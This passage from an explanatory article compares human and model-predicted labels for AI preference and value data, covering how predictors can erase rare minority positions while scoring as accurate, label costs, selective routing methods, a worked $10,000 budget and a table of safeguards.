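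The advantage also has limits. On a second dataset, in which more than 100 people rated the safety of each chatbot conversation, a model's error rose steadily as the target group became more specific and was generally higher for smaller racial groups. People were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Amin and colleagues warn against extending the result to political or cultural values without testing it there. Such values make up much of what a value-labeling pipeline collects.

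### How erasing a position can look accurate

Matching the accuracy of three to five labels is a weak standard. On a comment that divides a group evenly, the average of five labels is typically about 22 points off. On the prognosis question, where 10 percent of people side with the family, it is typically about 13 points off. A predictor can therefore be as accurate as five labels and still predict no support for the family.

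Suppose 10 percent of people side with the family, but a predictor estimates that nobody does. Its squared error is 0.1², or 0.01. An estimate from five human labels has an expected squared error of 0.09/5, or 0.018, so the predictor is more accurate than five labels and as accurate as nine. In general, if a share p of people hold a position, a predictor that gives it no support is as accurate as (1 − p)/p human labels. That is about 32 labels for a 3 percent position and 99 for a 1 percent position, so on this measure, erasing a position appears better the rarer the position is.

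Five people will also miss the family's side 59 percent of the time, because none of them holds it. But people's errors cancel out over many questions. Five human labels on each of 200 such questions will include about 100 for the family, while the predictor gives none. Amin and colleagues warn that a model with stable, biased estimates can reinforce a monoculture, and they recommend regular human checks, though the toxicity study doesn't show that its models erased rare judgments.

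*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a different measure, based on how many simulated answers a researcher can use and still get a reliable margin of error. It could miss the problem too. If 90 percent of people favor telling the patient, 28 real people would all favor it about 5 percent of the time, so 28 simulated answers that all favor it are still consistent with a 90–10 split.

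### What labels cost

Published prices depend heavily on the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid Prolific workers to answer two yes-or-no questions about German TikTok comments on immigration. Annotators in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) marked what a text praises or criticizes. Those in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) judged whether "they" refers to one person or several.

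Prices for expert and reflected labels have to be estimated from hours worked and hourly pay. The closest figure to an expert rate is the $28 to $90 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid for Community Alignment. Prolific's undated page *Get expert human feedback, fast* recommends paying at least $12 an hour and lists a usual fee of 42.8 percent for companies, so an hour of someone's time costs a company about $17 at the minimum rate.

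| Label | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human, yes-or-no questions about a comment | 8.3 cents | Hakimi and colleagues, 2026 |
| Human, sentiment, three people per text | 41 British pence | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, 2026 |
| Human, pronouns, per usable example | 93 cents | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, 2026 |
| Human, preference between two answers | $1 or more | Lambert's estimate for 2026 |
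| Better-paid human, preference | $0.93 to $3 | Zhang and colleagues' pay; assumes two minutes each |
| Reflected, from a person | about $34 | Prolific's rates, for the ten-hour, five-question procedure costed earlier |
| GPT-5.2, yes-or-no questions | 0.1 cents | Hakimi and colleagues, 2026 |
| Self-hosted model, sentiment | up to 0.25 cents | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, 2026 |
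| GPT-5.2 Pro, sentiment | about 36 cents | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, 2026 |

Discarding answers can more than double the price of human labels. In the pronoun study, crowdworkers cost 41 cents per example, but the researchers had to pay everyone and kept only some people's answers, which raised the price to 93 cents. Models aren't always cheap either. GPT-5.2 Pro is estimated to cost roughly two thirds as much as three human labels, assuming about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per text.

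Cheap labels can also be good. Hakimi and colleagues trained better classifiers on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) than on 3,800 human labels ($316). The advantage held when they took disagreement among annotators into account. But the labels followed a fixed definition of hostility to immigrants, which leaves less room for different values than the prognosis question does.

### Choosing which items people label

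A developer can save money by sending people only the items on which their labels are likely to help most. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, call their version of this HyPER. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collected both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 comparisons, a dataset they named MultiPref.
2. They trained reward models on different mixes of the two and scored them on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.
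3. They fitted a regression that predicts the score from the kinds of items that people labeled, such as those with long prompts or similar answers.
4. They used the regression to compare many new mixes without training on them, and chose the one with the highest predicted score.

The chosen mixes of human and model labels did 7 to 13 percent better on RewardBench than either kind alone. In a post for the research institute Ai2, Miranda (2024) reports that keeping about 37 percent of MultiPref's human labels and replacing the rest with model labels gave better results than keeping them all. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

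RewardBench marks one answer to each prompt as the better one. If it marked answer A on the prognosis question, one person in ten would be scored as wrong, while a model that always picks the majority's answer would be scored as right every time. Tuning a router to such a benchmark therefore favors sending these questions to the model instead of to people.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the allocation with the best average can leave a group badly served even when the budget could meet every group's needs. Its measure counts how much prediction error a human label removes, so, like the Bradley-Terry measure of information, it favors evenly divided questions. Even a perfect estimate of the split on those questions has an expected squared error of 0.25 for each label. On the prognosis question, a predictor that puts support for the family's side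 at 1 percent instead of 10 has an error of only about 0.1.

In experiments on four groups of simulated people with synthetic preferences, the researchers revealed the true labels for 20 percent of comparisons. Choosing the comparisons the model was least certain about raised the average score about 1.2 points more than choosing at random. For the worst-served tenth of people, the gain ranged from 0 to 0.6 points.

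Ding and colleagues' own method uses other models to estimate where the first model is wrong, and can give priority to people whose preferences the first model predicts badly. It beat random choice by about 5 points, both on average and for the worst-served tenth of people. But it depends on the other models not sharing the first model's bias. If they all give the family's side 1 percent, the method estimates an error of about 0.01 instead of 0.1, and so gives little priority to asking anyone.

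*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) used simulations to compare ways of choosing which answers to pair. The best method paired items as in a chess tournament and skipped pairs whose outcome looked certain. It ranked 100 items with fewer than 2,500 comparisons, while random pairing, the usual method, needed more than 17,500 to do better. But the simulation gives each item one true value and treats all disagreement as noise, so it can't show what happens to sincere minority positions. Careful selection also may not help much in practice. Hakimi and colleagues tried four selection methods on the TikTok comments, and none reliably beat random sampling.

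Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, instead work out how many people to ask about each question. The number should be proportional to

√(wA/c)

where w is the question's importance, c is the cost of an answer, and A is the variance that remains after making the best use of the model's predictions. On two surveys, this cut the squared error by about 11 percent compared with asking equal numbers of people about every question and ignoring the predictions. Most of the gain came from moving people between questions. In the political survey, the predictions were often nearly identical for everyone on polarized questions, which therefore needed more people.

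This rule still assigns people to lopsided questions. If the predictions are useless, A is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90–10 split, so the prognosis question gets 60 percent as many people as an evenly divided one. A developer who cares about error relative to the size of a position can set w to 1/p², where p is the minority's share. The prognosis question then gets three times as many people as an evenly divided one.

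A developer can also choose between kinds of human judgment. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, in which people either supply an item's true label or, at lower cost, say which of two models' labels is closer to it. The method uses a small labeled sample to set each item's chance of getting either kind of judgment, so that the final estimate is as precise as the budget allows. Dong and colleagues prove that some true labels are always necessary. If two models put support for the family at 1 and 4 percent, learning that 4 is closer wouldn't reveal that the real figure is 10.

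Routers that use models to find likely errors miss any error that all the models share. A developer can guard against this by giving every item some minimum chance of going to human labelers, however certain the prediction, and recording that chance. The resulting labels can also serve as the random sample that statistical correction needs. If a fifth of human labels go to random items, Ding's results suggest that the average score would be about a quarter of a point lower than with routing by uncertainty, and about one point lower than with Ding's own method.

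### A worked budget

Suppose a developer has $10,000 for one round of labels on questions like the prognosis one. The comparison below is illustrative and assumes that:

- people split 90–10 on every question, and human labels go to questions at random;
- a human label costs $1 and a predicted one 1 cent;
- a label from someone recruited because they side with families costs $2, which covers the screening;
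- the predictor keeps four fifths of the position's share each round, and the loop has run long enough to settle.

The price for recruited annotators is probably an overestimate. At Prolific's rates, asking ten people a one-minute screening question costs about $3 and finds one person who sides with the family. That person can then label many questions.

| | Training-only budget | Mixed budget |
|---|---|---|
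| 50,000 predicted labels | $500 | $500 |
| Human training labels | $9,500 | $5,500 |
| Correction sample | none | $2,000 |
| Targeted recruitment | none | $1,000 |
| Calibration set | none | $1,000 |
| Chance that a training label matches a random person's judgment | 86% | 82% |
| Family's side as a share of training labels | 4.9% | about 10% |

With the training-only budget, people supply 16 percent of the labels, and the family's side has a 4.9 percent share in the simple model of a labeling loop. With the mixed budget, the developer measures the real share on the correction sample each round and reweights the training labels to match, which keeps the family's side near 10 percent, with a standard error of about 0.7 points.

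The training-only budget scores higher on accuracy because it has lost half of the minority position. If the predictor always picked the majority's answer, the minority position would fall to 1.6 percent and accuracy would rise to 89 percent.

Extra human training labels are an expensive substitute for correction. To keep the position at 9 percent by dilution alone, people would have to supply 64 percent of the labels, or 90,000 labels each round, at a cost of $90,000.

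The targeted recruitment budget buys 500 labels from people who side with families. A random sample would need about 5,000 labels to include as many. These 500 labels don't improve either score in the table, but in a real pool, where the split varies between questions, they help show which questions the position applies to. The calibration set is large enough for five checks of about 180 labels each, the number needed to detect a fall from 10 to 5 percent.

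The mixed budget leaves 4,000 fewer human labels for training. If random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, what the reward model learns from these labels will have about 31 percent more random error. Moving the correction and calibration labels into training in later rounds recovers some of the loss.

How much the protection helps depends on the predictor. If the predictor keeps 99 percent of the position's share each round, the position settles at 9.5 percent even with the training-only budget, and the mixed budget adds little beyond reassurance. The developer can't tell whether this is the case without some random human labels, so it makes sense to buy a few hundred before deciding on the rest.

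A larger correction sample may be better when the goal is a single accurate figure. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, divided 1,000 responses from a US dietary survey between training a model and correcting its estimates. The corrected average was most accurate with 200 for training and 800 for correction. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) derives a rule for this split from how quickly a model improves with more training data. A reward model has to learn about thousands of questions, so it probably needs a larger share for training.

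In a test with 100 human responses, Krsteski and colleagues also found that a shared correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups they report but raised it for women, from 4.6 to 7.3 percent.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses | What drives its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels in every round | A position sliding all the way to zero | Most of the loss when the predictor is strongly biased | The number of predicted labels to balance |
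| Statistical correction | Bias in a position's overall share | Labels on the wrong questions; errors that cancel out between groups | The size of the random human sample |
| Checks on freshness | Chatbot answers and outdated labels that pass for current human judgments | Views that an assistant has already shaped | Supervision and record keeping |
| Returning to underrepresented groups | Positions going unrecorded because nobody asked the people who hold them | Positions spread thinly across every group, unless the developer screens for views | Screening, pay and repeat visits |
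| Quotas and weights | Minority labels having too little influence on training | Positions with no labels; mistakes that look like positions | Lost precision |
| Calibration set | Narrowing that nobody notices | Positions too rare for the set to contain | The number of groups and kinds of question to check |
| Human reflected labels | A model's predicted consensus passing for a real one | What people would say after a different procedure | Hours of each person's time |

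The costs in the last column overlap, because a developer who runs supervised sessions with a random sample of people can use the same labels to correct this round's predictions, find out how many unsupervised annotators are using chatbots, and add to the next round's training data. Reflection is much harder to fit into an ordinary budget, since at about $34 a label, the whole $10,000 would buy fewer than 300 labels.
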